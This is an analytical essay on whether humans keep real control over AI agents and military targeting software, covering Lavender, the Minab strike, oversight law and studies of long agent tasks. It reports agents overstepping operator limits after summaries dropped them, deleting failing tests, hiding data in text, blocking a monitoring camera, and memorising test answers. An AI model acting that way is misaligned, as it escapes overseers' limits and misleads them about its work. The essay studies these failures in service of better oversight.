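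A time limit alone is therefore a poor closing condition for this task, because it can stop the agent at any point. A better design has the time limit trigger a cancellation, or lets the agent finish a small batch that leaves the database usable. Neither method can recall emails the agent has already sent to the first 6,000 customers, so the agent should email customers only after the whole conversion has succeeded.

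## When is the human choice of goal only nominal?

The usual defence of a phase limit is that a person who chose a task's goal may still control the task, even if they cannot take back control in time once the machine is steering the last seconds or running the command. This defence fails if the person only appeared to choose the goal.

A human's choice of goal may be only nominal when a machine supplies the options. A commander can pick one of three strikes proposed by software, but the software has already left out everything else, perhaps including waiting a day. The company Scale AI has described "agentic warfare", in which AI agents would propose courses of action to commanders. Just Security points out that it is unclear where this fits in the Pentagon's definitions of autonomy, which deal with weapons.

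The person may also lack the time or information to reject a bad proposal. An officer who sees only a name, a photograph and a score of 0.9 can accept the score or distrust it on principle, but cannot check whether it is right. Checking it would require both other evidence and enough time to read that evidence.

A third problem arises when the goal is so broad that the agent decides what it means while carrying it out. Suppose a manager tells an agent to cut the cost of customer support. The agent could write better help pages, shorten calls or remove the phone number from the website. All of these satisfy the instruction, but they are different policies, and the manager might have refused one of them. Choosing between them looks like execution because it comes after the instruction, but in making that choice the agent decides what the company is trying to do.

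### A test for real influence

A simple test of control is whether the outcome would have changed if the person had judged differently. If a supervisor refuses a request and a colleague approves the same request a minute later, the supervisor's control is nominal.

However, someone with a working "refuse" button passes this test even if they never look at the screen. We therefore also need to ask whether the person would have judged differently if the proposal had been wrong. If a reviewer refuses 14% of wrong proposals and half of those refusals stand, the reviewer stops 7% of wrong proposals. Refusals of sound proposals matter too, since a reviewer who refuses a random 14% of all proposals stops just as many wrong ones without judging any.

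The counterfactual test can mislead when a group decides. If a panel of five votes unanimously, no single member could have changed the result, although the panel as a whole controlled it.

Nobody can rerun a decision to see how it would have gone, so an assessor has to rely on things that can be measured:

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | How long the person spends on each case | A slow reviewer may be distracted, and a quick one may have an easy question |
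| Independent information | Whether the person consults evidence the machine did not produce or select | Two sources may both rely on the same old database |
| Real alternatives | How often people choose something that was not on the machine's list | People may leave an "other" box empty because they have no time to fill it in |
| Authority to refuse | What happened after past refusals, both to the task and to the person who refused | There may be too few refusals to examine |
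| Refusals of planted errors | The share of wrong proposals refused, compared with the share of sound ones | Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests |

Tests with planted errors come closest to showing what people would have chosen without the machine's suggestion, because the assessor knows that each error should be refused. In Anthropic's planted-command study, for example, testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. But such a test does not show whether people would have chosen a different goal on their own.

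A developer could test whether the human choice of goal is only nominal by varying which plan the AI suggests first. Suppose 100 users with the same request see plan A first, and another 100 see plan B first. If 90 people in the first group end up with plan A and only 10 in the second do, the first suggestion largely determined the outcome. If about the same number in each group end up with plan A, the first suggestion made little difference.

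### Who decides in a coding session?

The largest published measurement of how users and AI divide decisions is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

To get these figures, Anthropic had a language model read each session's transcript and list the meaningful decisions. The model classified each decision as planning or execution and attributed it to the user or to Claude. Planning here is nearly the same as goal-setting, while execution includes choices such as which files to edit. The result therefore seems encouraging for people who want humans to keep setting the goals.

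The 70% may overstate how much of the goal-setting came from users, because a user can adopt a plan that the agent suggested. Suppose a user complains that a web page is slow, the agent proposes storing earlier results so the page doesn't have to fetch them again, and the user agrees. A classifier could reasonably credit the user with that decision. If it credits the user with seven of a session's ten planning decisions, four of those seven might be agreement with the agent's ideas. Anthropic's article does not explain how the classifier treats such cases.

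The share of decisions made by the user or the agent also doesn't measure how important each decision was. A single execution decision can matter more than all the user's planning. For example, when an agent deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault, its choice of which files to change counts as execution, but it also changes the requirements for completing the task.

The sample includes only interactive sessions, so it leaves out some of the most autonomous use, in which a company builds Claude Code into an automated pipeline. People probably make fewer decisions per action there, so their share of decisions across all use may be lower than 70%. Anthropic also acknowledges that its classifiers are hard to validate, because many sessions are too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard.

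The study's findings on expertise are more directly relevant to whether users have real control. A second classifier rated how well each user understood the task, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. Claude took about 12 actions on average after a prompt from an expert, compared with about five after a prompt from a novice. Yet sessions by users rated intermediate or higher reached verified success 28–33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5–7% of everyone else.

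Experts therefore let the agent do more per instruction and still got what they wanted more often. This suggests that a longer autonomous phase need not reduce the user's control over the goal, if the user knows what a correct result looks like. But this is not conclusive, because a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and a session that went well could make its user look more expert. Anthropic's comparison of sessions with similar work, value and subject matter would not remove that problem.

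When Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per turn, twice as many as when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions. These longer turns are more concerning than the experts' longer turns because the user had contributed little to the plan.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

Software that recommends targets leaves a person to approve every strike, so people formally keep full control. The most disputed example is Lavender, which the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad for bombing. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in +972 and Local Call, which also shared their sources' accounts with the Guardian, according to Fortune (2024). Abraham's report relies on six unnamed intelligence sources, according to The Conversation.

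According to allegations in a report quoted by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why the machine had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and described normally spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. The report also put Lavender's error rate at 10%, according to an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Another system, called Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted the army when a marked person went home.

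The army denies much of this. In a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, it said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, and that its tools help analysts gather and analyse information. It also said its rules require analysts to verify targets independently, according to an article excerpted in the AI Incident Database. In an earlier statement, it acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

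Both sides therefore accept that software helps the army find targets and that people approve the strikes. They disagree about whether Lavender identifies people or only organises information about them, and about how carefully analysts check the results. The army's account of its rules and the sources' account of their practice could both be accurate, since officers can ignore a rule. Figures on how often analysts rejected people Lavender had marked, and why, would be better evidence than either account, but the army does not appear to have published any.

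If the allegations are true, the short reviews made the scale of the system possible. Twenty officers working ten-hour days could finish 37,000 reviews in about a day at 20 seconds each. At half an hour each, they would need about three months.

At an error rate of 10%, the software would wrongly mark about 3,700 people as fighters. Checking that the target is male would catch only the errors involving women and miss every wrongly marked man. Spending ten minutes on that check instead of 20 seconds would not have helped. The officer needed evidence about whether the man was a fighter and the authority to reject the name if that evidence was weak.

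### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian deaths in war, counted at least 157 people killed, most of them children. An initial US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, though it has said the attack "correlated" with US strikes on a nearby military base.

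Independent experts commissioned by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the missile's intended point of impact, according to the Associated Press's *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The missile apparently hit the target people had given it, so the mistake was in choosing the target.

US officials have confirmed that AI played a part in the wider campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The US version of Maven used Anthropic's Claude. Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

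No public evidence shows that Maven or Claude suggested the school. Most reporting points to old intelligence and human error. The building was once part of an Iranian naval base, but a wall had separated the two since 2015, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that in 2019 an analyst noted changes at the site using a tool not connected to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

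*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who blamed the people who compile target lists. They said the military uses AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, while a fixed site like the school would probably come from a list built up over decades. But these sources were unnamed and spoke less than three weeks after the strike. The Washington Post reported that planners had added hundreds of locations shortly before the war, and that it was unclear whether the school was among them. Maven could also have given an old entry a higher priority, though there is no public evidence of that either.

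Another theory is that AI sped up the campaign so much that people stopped checking. Three people familiar with military vetting told the Washington Post that older targets may not have been checked again, given the campaign's speed and scale. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether the military did an optional check of the intelligence. The theory is plausible, but the planners could have checked fixed targets before the war began. At half an hour per target, 50 analysts could check 1,000 targets in one ten-hour day. If nobody rechecked the school, staffing and priorities were probably part of the reason.

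Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether AI misidentified the school is too narrow, because AI is one part of a larger targeting system. The counterfactual test supports this view. The public does not know who approved the target. If that person saw only an out-of-date entry for a military site, an extra hour with the same entry would probably not have changed the decision, but a recent satellite photograph might have. Albergotti writes that even an internet search could have revealed the school, and military experts told him the military would have removed the target if anyone had identified it as a school. On this account, the people with authority to refuse the strike lacked the information that would have given them a reason to.

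AI could help supply that information. Since the strike, the military and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven so that it can flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell whether a building has a civilian use, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, citing Bloomberg. Maven still cannot correct the official databases itself.

However, a language model would be a poor sole check. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) reports a test by the evaluation company Vals in which Claude Opus 5.5 marked an Iranian primary school as a military target in 69–72% of simulated trials. The test shows that a newer model can make the same kind of mistake, though it does not show what an earlier model did in February.

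Investigators gave their findings to US Central Command in April. An official later said the failures went back years and may have involved several layers of error, according to KEYT. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the November elections. The Pentagon does not appear to have released the report by early December.

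At a congressional hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She said that the person making the final decision often lacks the time, information or ability to challenge a recommendation, and that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Faster decisions alone do not prove that people have lost control, because the software may have removed only waiting and paperwork. To find out, an army would have to record how much of the saved time had previously been spent on checking.

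### Tracking and tracing

Critics of autonomous weapons often call for *meaningful human control*, but governments disagree on what it requires. The US prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard in Directive 3000.09. According to Just Security, the US told the United Nations in 2016 that this phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact account, with two conditions, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). *Tracking* requires the whole system, including its people and machines, to respond to the relevant facts of the situation and to the relevant moral reasons of those who design and use it. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others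 may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. An automatic brake that stops for a child tracks the driver's reasons even if the driver is looking elsewhere. A targeting system may fail to track anyone's reasons because its data are out of date, even if an officer approves every target.

If the reporting is right, the targeting system at Minab failed the tracking condition. Its users had a strong reason not to attack a school, and an analyst had recorded relevant changes at the site, but that information did not affect the decision. Tracing is harder to assess because the person who approved the target may not have known how old the intelligence was or that two databases were not connected. The people who knew about the databases may have had no part in choosing the target.

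Designers, commanders and civilians have different reasons, and the account does not settle which ones a system should follow when they conflict. It also sets no threshold for how reliably a system must respond to those reasons. An assessor could still test tracking by changing a relevant fact, for example by adding a school to the records of a simulated target and checking whether the system takes that target off its list.

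### Who gets the blame

Nominal control can make it easier to blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system may absorb the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it.

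One of her cases is Air France 447, where misleading warnings and gaps in training contributed to the pilots' errors. Explaining the crash only by pilot error leaves out the changes that would best protect the next crew.

Futurism, citing the New York Times, reported that officials investigating the Minab strike looked into whether AI was at fault, but said that whatever they found, it was ultimately "human error". This must be true in one sense, because people built the databases and decided how to use the software, but it does not identify which people were responsible. The officer who approved the target, the analysts who did not update its entry and the managers who left two databases unconnected made different mistakes, and each would need a different remedy.

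People can also blame the machine too readily. An officer who had time to check a target but chose not to could say that the software recommended it. After Minab, many critics suspected AI before there was evidence of its role, and that suspicion could have drawn attention away from the databases. Records of what each person saw, how long they had and whether they could refuse would help in both cases.

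### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias.

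Knowing about a bias may do little to reduce it. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants knew that code could pass its tests and still be wrong, but they missed most of the silent faults. Article 14 does not set a minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors. A company could therefore provide warnings, training and a stop button without showing that anyone uses them well.

Other parts of the Act are closer to the measures in the table. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 generally requires two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities are exempt in some cases.

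These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so Article 14 would not govern a system like Lavender or Maven.

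### When a quick approval is enough

A quick approval can still be a real decision if people set the goals, rules and options carefully beforehand. A pilot who reaches decision height in fog has a second or two to decide whether to continue the landing. That is enough time because regulators and the airline have already settled what the pilot must be able to see. The pilot also looks at the runway directly rather than relying on the autopilot, and can abandon the landing if in doubt.

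The same argument can apply to weapons and software. A ship's captain may have three seconds to approve defensive fire under rules that officers and lawyers spent weeks writing. A programmer who has specified which checks a script must pass may need only a moment to accept the result. Even a 20-second review of a target could be adequate if analysts had already built a strong case and the officer had only to confirm one specific thing. Lavender's critics deny that this happened, since their sources said officers did not have to examine why the system had flagged a person.

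This reply shifts the test from the final approver to the people who did the earlier work. They must have had the time, information, alternatives and authority that the approver lacks. Their work must also still be accurate when someone relies on it, and the reports about Minab suggest that this was the weak point.

Suppose 1% of the buildings on a target list change their use each year. After seven years without an update, about 68 of every 1,000 entries are wrong. If analysts recheck every entry in the month before a strike, fewer than one in 1,000 will have changed since the last check. An army could therefore give each approval an expiry date and block the autonomous phase after that date. It could also show the final approver the date of the evidence and any changes that analysts have noted since. That would require connecting the target database to the tools analysts use to record those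 changes.

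## Do many safe phases add up to a safe task?

Rechecking the evidence before each approval makes a single phase safer, but long tasks contain many phases. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls to build one program. A person could have good reasons to approve every call and still end up with a program that leaks customer data.

Safe phases can make up an unsafe task in three ways. Small chances of error can accumulate over many phases. Changes that each stay within the rules can add up to one that nobody would have allowed. The system can also take an action in one phase because of its effect on later phases.

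### How errors accumulate

If each phase independently has a 1% chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one such error in 100 phases is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep the risk for the whole task at 1%, the designer would need an error rate of about 0.01% per phase.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same reasoning to work out how many steps a system can complete. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, it has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps without a mistake. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%.

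The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the system never corrects a mistake. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applied a constant rate to AI agents, measuring a task's length by how long a human takes to do it. At a constant rate, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete 80% of 20-minute ones. Toby Ord, who wrote the paper, concluded in 2026 that the failure rate instead falls as a task goes on.

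Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the success curves behind this conclusion can't support it. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and an agent's few successes on long tasks come mostly from the easier ones, so the failure rate would seem to fall even if it were constant within every task. Zhao instead compares repeated runs of the same task, using data from the AI evaluator METR. In one release of the data, the results for five leading models ruled out a failure rate that is constant or falling on average, under assumptions that the data can't verify. In the next release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times.

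If an agent's failure rate stays constant as it works, splitting the work into phases does not change the total risk. If the rate rises, starting each phase fresh should lower the total risk. If the rate falls, each fresh start puts the agent back at the point where it is most likely to fail.

The rate might rise because a model's earlier mistakes can lead it to make more. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, and asked them to add one number per turn to a running total. Qwen3-32B, the best model in that experiment, was almost always right on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the conversation history, models made more mistakes later on. Models that reason before answering did not have this problem, so a fresh start may help current models less.

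Starting each phase in a new session also leaves earlier errors in the work itself. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models documents from 52 professional fields and asked for pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting a ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merging them again. Each edit ran in a new session, so only the documents carried over. After 20 edits, three of the leading models of early 2026 had corrupted an average of about 25% of the content.

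About 80% of this damage came from a few large failures, in which a pair of edits lowered the document's score by at least 10 points out of 100. A short test would have been misleading, because GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91 after two edits but 48 and 64 after 20. The results were much better for Python code, which 17 of the 19 models edited without loss.

Long chains can succeed if the system corrects errors at each step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes just over a million moves, and single models at the time went wrong within a few hundred. The paper's system, MAKER, gave each move to a separate agent. It collected answers until one led all the others by a set number of votes, and it discarded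 answers with warning signs such as the wrong format. MAKER completed more than a million steps without an error.

The voting made this possible. Suppose each answer is right 99% of the time, and all the wrong answers agree with each other. If the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, the system picks the wrong move with probability 1/(1 + 99ᵏ). It would make at least one mistake in about two out of three attempts at the puzzle with a required lead of three votes, and in about one in a hundred with a required lead of four.

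Few real tasks suit this method as well as the puzzle, which the researchers had divided beforehand into steps with exact answers. Voting also fails when the voters all make the same mistake. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that long-range planning usually has no correct answer to check against, so early errors compound.

### Small changes and what they leave behind

Voting cannot help when every phase works as intended. Suppose a shop lets an agent raise a price by up to 2% at a time without approval, but sets no limit on the total increase. After 35 increases of 2%, the price has doubled.

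Different kinds of changes can also combine to cause harm. In one phase, an agent makes a folder public so that a designer can download a logo. In a later phase, it saves a list of customers in the same folder, which makes the list public. A person might reasonably approve either action alone, and whoever approves the second may not know about the first.

The link between the two phases is the folder's setting, which stayed in place after the first phase closed. Several other things can carry over in the same way:

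| What carries over | How it can affect a later phase |
|---|---|
| Files | An error in a ledger becomes the starting point for the next edit |
| Memory | A summary of earlier work may leave out a rule that still applies |
| Permissions | Access that someone granted for one repair remains open during the next job |
| Money | Many small purchases use up the budget or commit the buyer to further costs |
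| The person's beliefs | After reading that all tests passed, a person may check later work less carefully |

### Keeping the goal but losing the limits

A language model can only take in a limited amount of text, so during long tasks the harness may replace the older part of the conversation with a summary. The summary can record the goal and the progress so far but omit what the agent must not do.

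Ying, Wu and colleagues studied this in *The Missing Boundary* (2026), running five models through simulated tasks 1,800 times in total, across 16 fields of work such as email, refunds and database maintenance. Every task was legitimate, no attacker was involved, and the agent always had an authorised way to proceed. They counted a violation only if a forbidden action changed something in the simulated world.

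The first experiment had 1,200 runs in six fields. The researchers varied whether the task was urgent, whether the agent could still see the operator's limits, and whether the software offered an action that broke them. Averaged over urgent and ordinary tasks, the violation rates were:

| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can see the limits | 0% | 9.3% |
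| Summary omits the limits | 0% | 55% |

Urgency mattered less. When the summary omitted the limits and a forbidden action was available, it raised the rate from 49% to 61%.

The researchers then tested agents in ten new fields, on urgent tasks where the limits were missing and a forbidden action was available. Agents broke the limits in 62% of 250 runs, with rates from 30% to 92% depending on the model. When the researchers restored the limits and kept everything else the same, agents committed no violations in another 250 runs.

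In four fields with high violation rates, agents broke the limits in 87% of runs when the summary of the conversation omitted them and in none when the summary kept them, so shortening the conversation was not in itself the problem.

In one of these tasks, an operator asked an agent to plan how to return a live service to an earlier version, but not to carry out the plan. If a preliminary check failed, the agent was to wait for the person in charge of the release. The check failed. The summary the agent then received included only the objective, the failed check, and the fact that it could restore the earlier version directly, and the agent restored it. When the summary also included the operator's limits, the same model asked for permission.

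The researchers wrote summaries that left the limits out, so the experiment cannot show how often real summaries omit them. "Loss of control" may also suggest more defiance than there was, because agents that could not see the limits could not have knowingly broken them. They could still have asked before changing a live system, and some did.

Restoring the limits does not prevent every violation either. In the first experiment, agents that could see their full instructions still broke them in 28 of the 300 runs where a forbidden action was available. Removing the forbidden action from the software prevented every violation, almost by definition, regardless of what the agent remembered.

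### Training an agent one step at a time

An agent may also act in one phase to earn more reward in a later one. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns reward, so it can teach an agent to do this when it adds up rewards over a whole task.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Correct tests earn 1 point, whether they are thorough or easy. The program then earns 0.6 points if the tests are thorough, or 1 point if they are easy. The total is 1.6 points with thorough tests and 2 with easy ones, so training favours easy tests, even though each step looks acceptable by itself.

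Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove this incentive. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and training works as follows:

1. The agent takes one step, such as writing the tests.
2. The step earns any immediate reward.
3. An overseer, which can be a person or a model, judges how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing how things turn out.
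4. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour at that step using only the immediate reward and the overseer's judgement. Rewards from later steps do not count.
5. The agent takes the next step, and the process repeats.

In the example, both kinds of test now earn 1 point at the first step, so the agent has no incentive to write easy ones. An overseer who sees that thorough tests will be more useful can give them a higher score. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from steps the overseer can recognise as useful.

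The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small test environments:

- In a programming task like the one above, ordinary training produced easy tests and programs that did well on them but badly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA's agents earned less reward in training but did better on the separate tests.
- In a loan task, the agent rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that knowing the nationality would improve the score. With ordinary training, the agent learned to hide it in the tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, nationality did not affect the decision.
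- In a simple grid world, the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera and score twice. With MONA, it pushed in one box.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used the original researchers' published data for a neural-network version of the grid world to confirm the size of the effect. Ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases. MONA led to no cheating, and its agent did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

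That result used an ideal overseer. Heath also trained models to act as the overseer. With the best of these, the agent again did not cheat, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The pilot used about 1,500 training steps, versus about a million in the original work, so the agent may have learned too little. An agent that rarely manages the task also has few chances to cheat.

Even with a good overseer, an agent trained with MONA won't learn excellent strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, an AI system that plays the board game Go. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. The researchers do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough.

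The overseer must also judge steps by their expected value rather than by their results. When the researchers in the loan task scored each rewritten application by how well a fixed model then completed the task, the agent went back to hiding the nationality.

### Why short phases don't produce short-term aims

Pausing an agent after every step does not have the same effect as MONA, because it changes when the agent acts but not the habits it learned in training. If training rewarded results over whole tasks, the agent may write easy tests in the first phase even if it has to wait a day for permission to start the second. The pause gives a person a chance to notice, but the tests are correct and look harmless.

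Training for short-term aims does not limit the reachable set either. An agent trained with MONA can still delete a database in one step if it has permission. It can also cheat within a step, for example by writing a program that contains the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend keeping each step well below the size at which one step could be unacceptably dangerous. A designer who wants both protections has to change the training and limit permissions.

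Short-term aims are also hard to guarantee. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) trained agents to maximise only the current round's reward in a game where cooperating now improved later rounds. These agents should not have cooperated, but some learned to when the researchers added an outer loop that repeatedly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, because this selected agents that had set up good later rounds. Moving agents between copies of the environment solved the problem in simple tests but did not work well in a simulated news recommender. Similarly, a company that trained its agents one step at a time but kept whichever version did best on whole tasks could bring back the long-term incentive.

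Keeping training tasks short gives only limited reassurance. *Scheming AIs* (2023) points out that training puts no direct pressure on a model to care about anything after an episode ends, whether the episode lasts five minutes or a year. It offers a tentative intuition that longer episodes make longer-term goals more likely. It also considers developers who deliberately use short episodes to train a model to pursue long-term goals.

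### Limited services or general agents?

An older dispute concerns whether advanced AI should consist of limited services or general agents. Eric Drexler argued for services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He reasoned that people want particular things, such as a translation or a chip design, and that a system with a limited task, time and resources can provide each of them. Other services can develop new services. Drexler argued that the collection could eventually match a general agent's abilities without becoming a single agent with goals of its own.

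MAKER is a small example of this idea, since narrow steps together solved a puzzle that single models failed to solve. But people had already divided the puzzle into moves. In an ordinary project, someone or something has to decide which services to use, in what order, and when the result is good enough. If an AI coordinator does this for months, it takes over much of the goal-setting and carries information from one service to the next, so limiting each service does much less to limit the whole.

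In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues argue that the risks to people increase as users give up control, and they favour agents that leave people some control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported a large Soviet missile attack and people found the error by checking other sources. Their argument supports keeping people involved, but it does not explain how people should follow a task with 500 steps. Someone who approves each step in turn can still miss the combined effect of the steps.

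The writer Gwern Branwen doubts that limits on AI autonomy will last. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that autonomous systems, unlike systems that only advise people, don't have to wait for a person and can become more capable by choosing their own actions, including what information to gather and how long to think. Companies that keep people in the loop would then lose business to those that don't.

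The lengthening turns in Claude Code fit this prediction, but the customer-database test suggests that restrictions do not always reduce performance. Whether companies keep a limit depends largely on who pays when something goes wrong. Suppose removing a limit saves a company £100 per job but adds a one-in-1,000 chance of a £500,000 loss, which averages £500 per job. A company that bears the whole loss should keep the limit. If other people bear 90% of the loss, the company's share averages £50 per job, and it profits from removing the limit. Liability rules could therefore affect whether limited systems survive competition.

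### Checking the whole task

A reviewer can compare the finished work with the original goal instead of relying on approvals of its parts. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) show why this matters in *SpecBench*. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then used the features together. For a database, for example, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping results separately, and the hidden tests combined them in one query.

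Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed the hidden ones. The 90th percentile of the gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised answers. Honest mistakes in fitting the parts together would also produce a gap, though the researchers treat all of it as cheating. Either way, someone who checked only the parts would miss the problem.

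A final review comes too late for emails that the agent has already sent. It also requires a copy of the original work, and it can be too much work for one person. Automatic comparisons during the task can help. Most of the damage that Laban and colleagues found came from a few large failures, so software that compared a ledger's entries and totals before and after each edit might catch much of that damage.

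### Capping the total

A *cumulative budget* limits the total effect of all the phases. The shop could allow price increases of up to 2% at a time, but never to more than 10% above the starting price. A company could let an agent spend up to £50 per purchase and £500 per task.

Software outside the agent has to keep the count, and starting a new session must not reset it. The count also has to cover every agent working on the task, or ten agents could each spend the full £500.

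Budgets work for money, deleted files and messages sent, but some harms can't be usefully counted. An agent can leak a password with one message. Exposing the customer list in a public folder takes only two actions, so preventing it requires a rule about the combination, such as a ban on storing personal data in public folders.

### Clearing state between phases

Designers can also reduce what carries over from one phase to the next. MAKER gave each agent only the information it needed for its own move, which kept earlier text from confusing it. Similarly, credentials that expire keep access granted in one phase from lasting into later ones.

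The agent also needs to remember its limits, so clearing everything would be a mistake. Ying and colleagues recommend that the harness permanently keep authorisations, prohibitions and stopping conditions, even when it shortens the rest of the history. The harness can copy them word for word into every phase, and software permissions can enforce the most important ones.

Even after a thorough reset, the work itself remains and can carry unwanted information. In the loan task, the agent saw only the rewritten application when it made its decision, but the tone of the text still conveyed the applicant's nationality. Almost any output detailed enough to help the next phase could carry similar information.

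Nobody can erase past spending or the beliefs a person has formed. The nearest equivalent to erasing beliefs is to bring in a reviewer who has not read the agent's progress reports and give them only the original request and the finished work.
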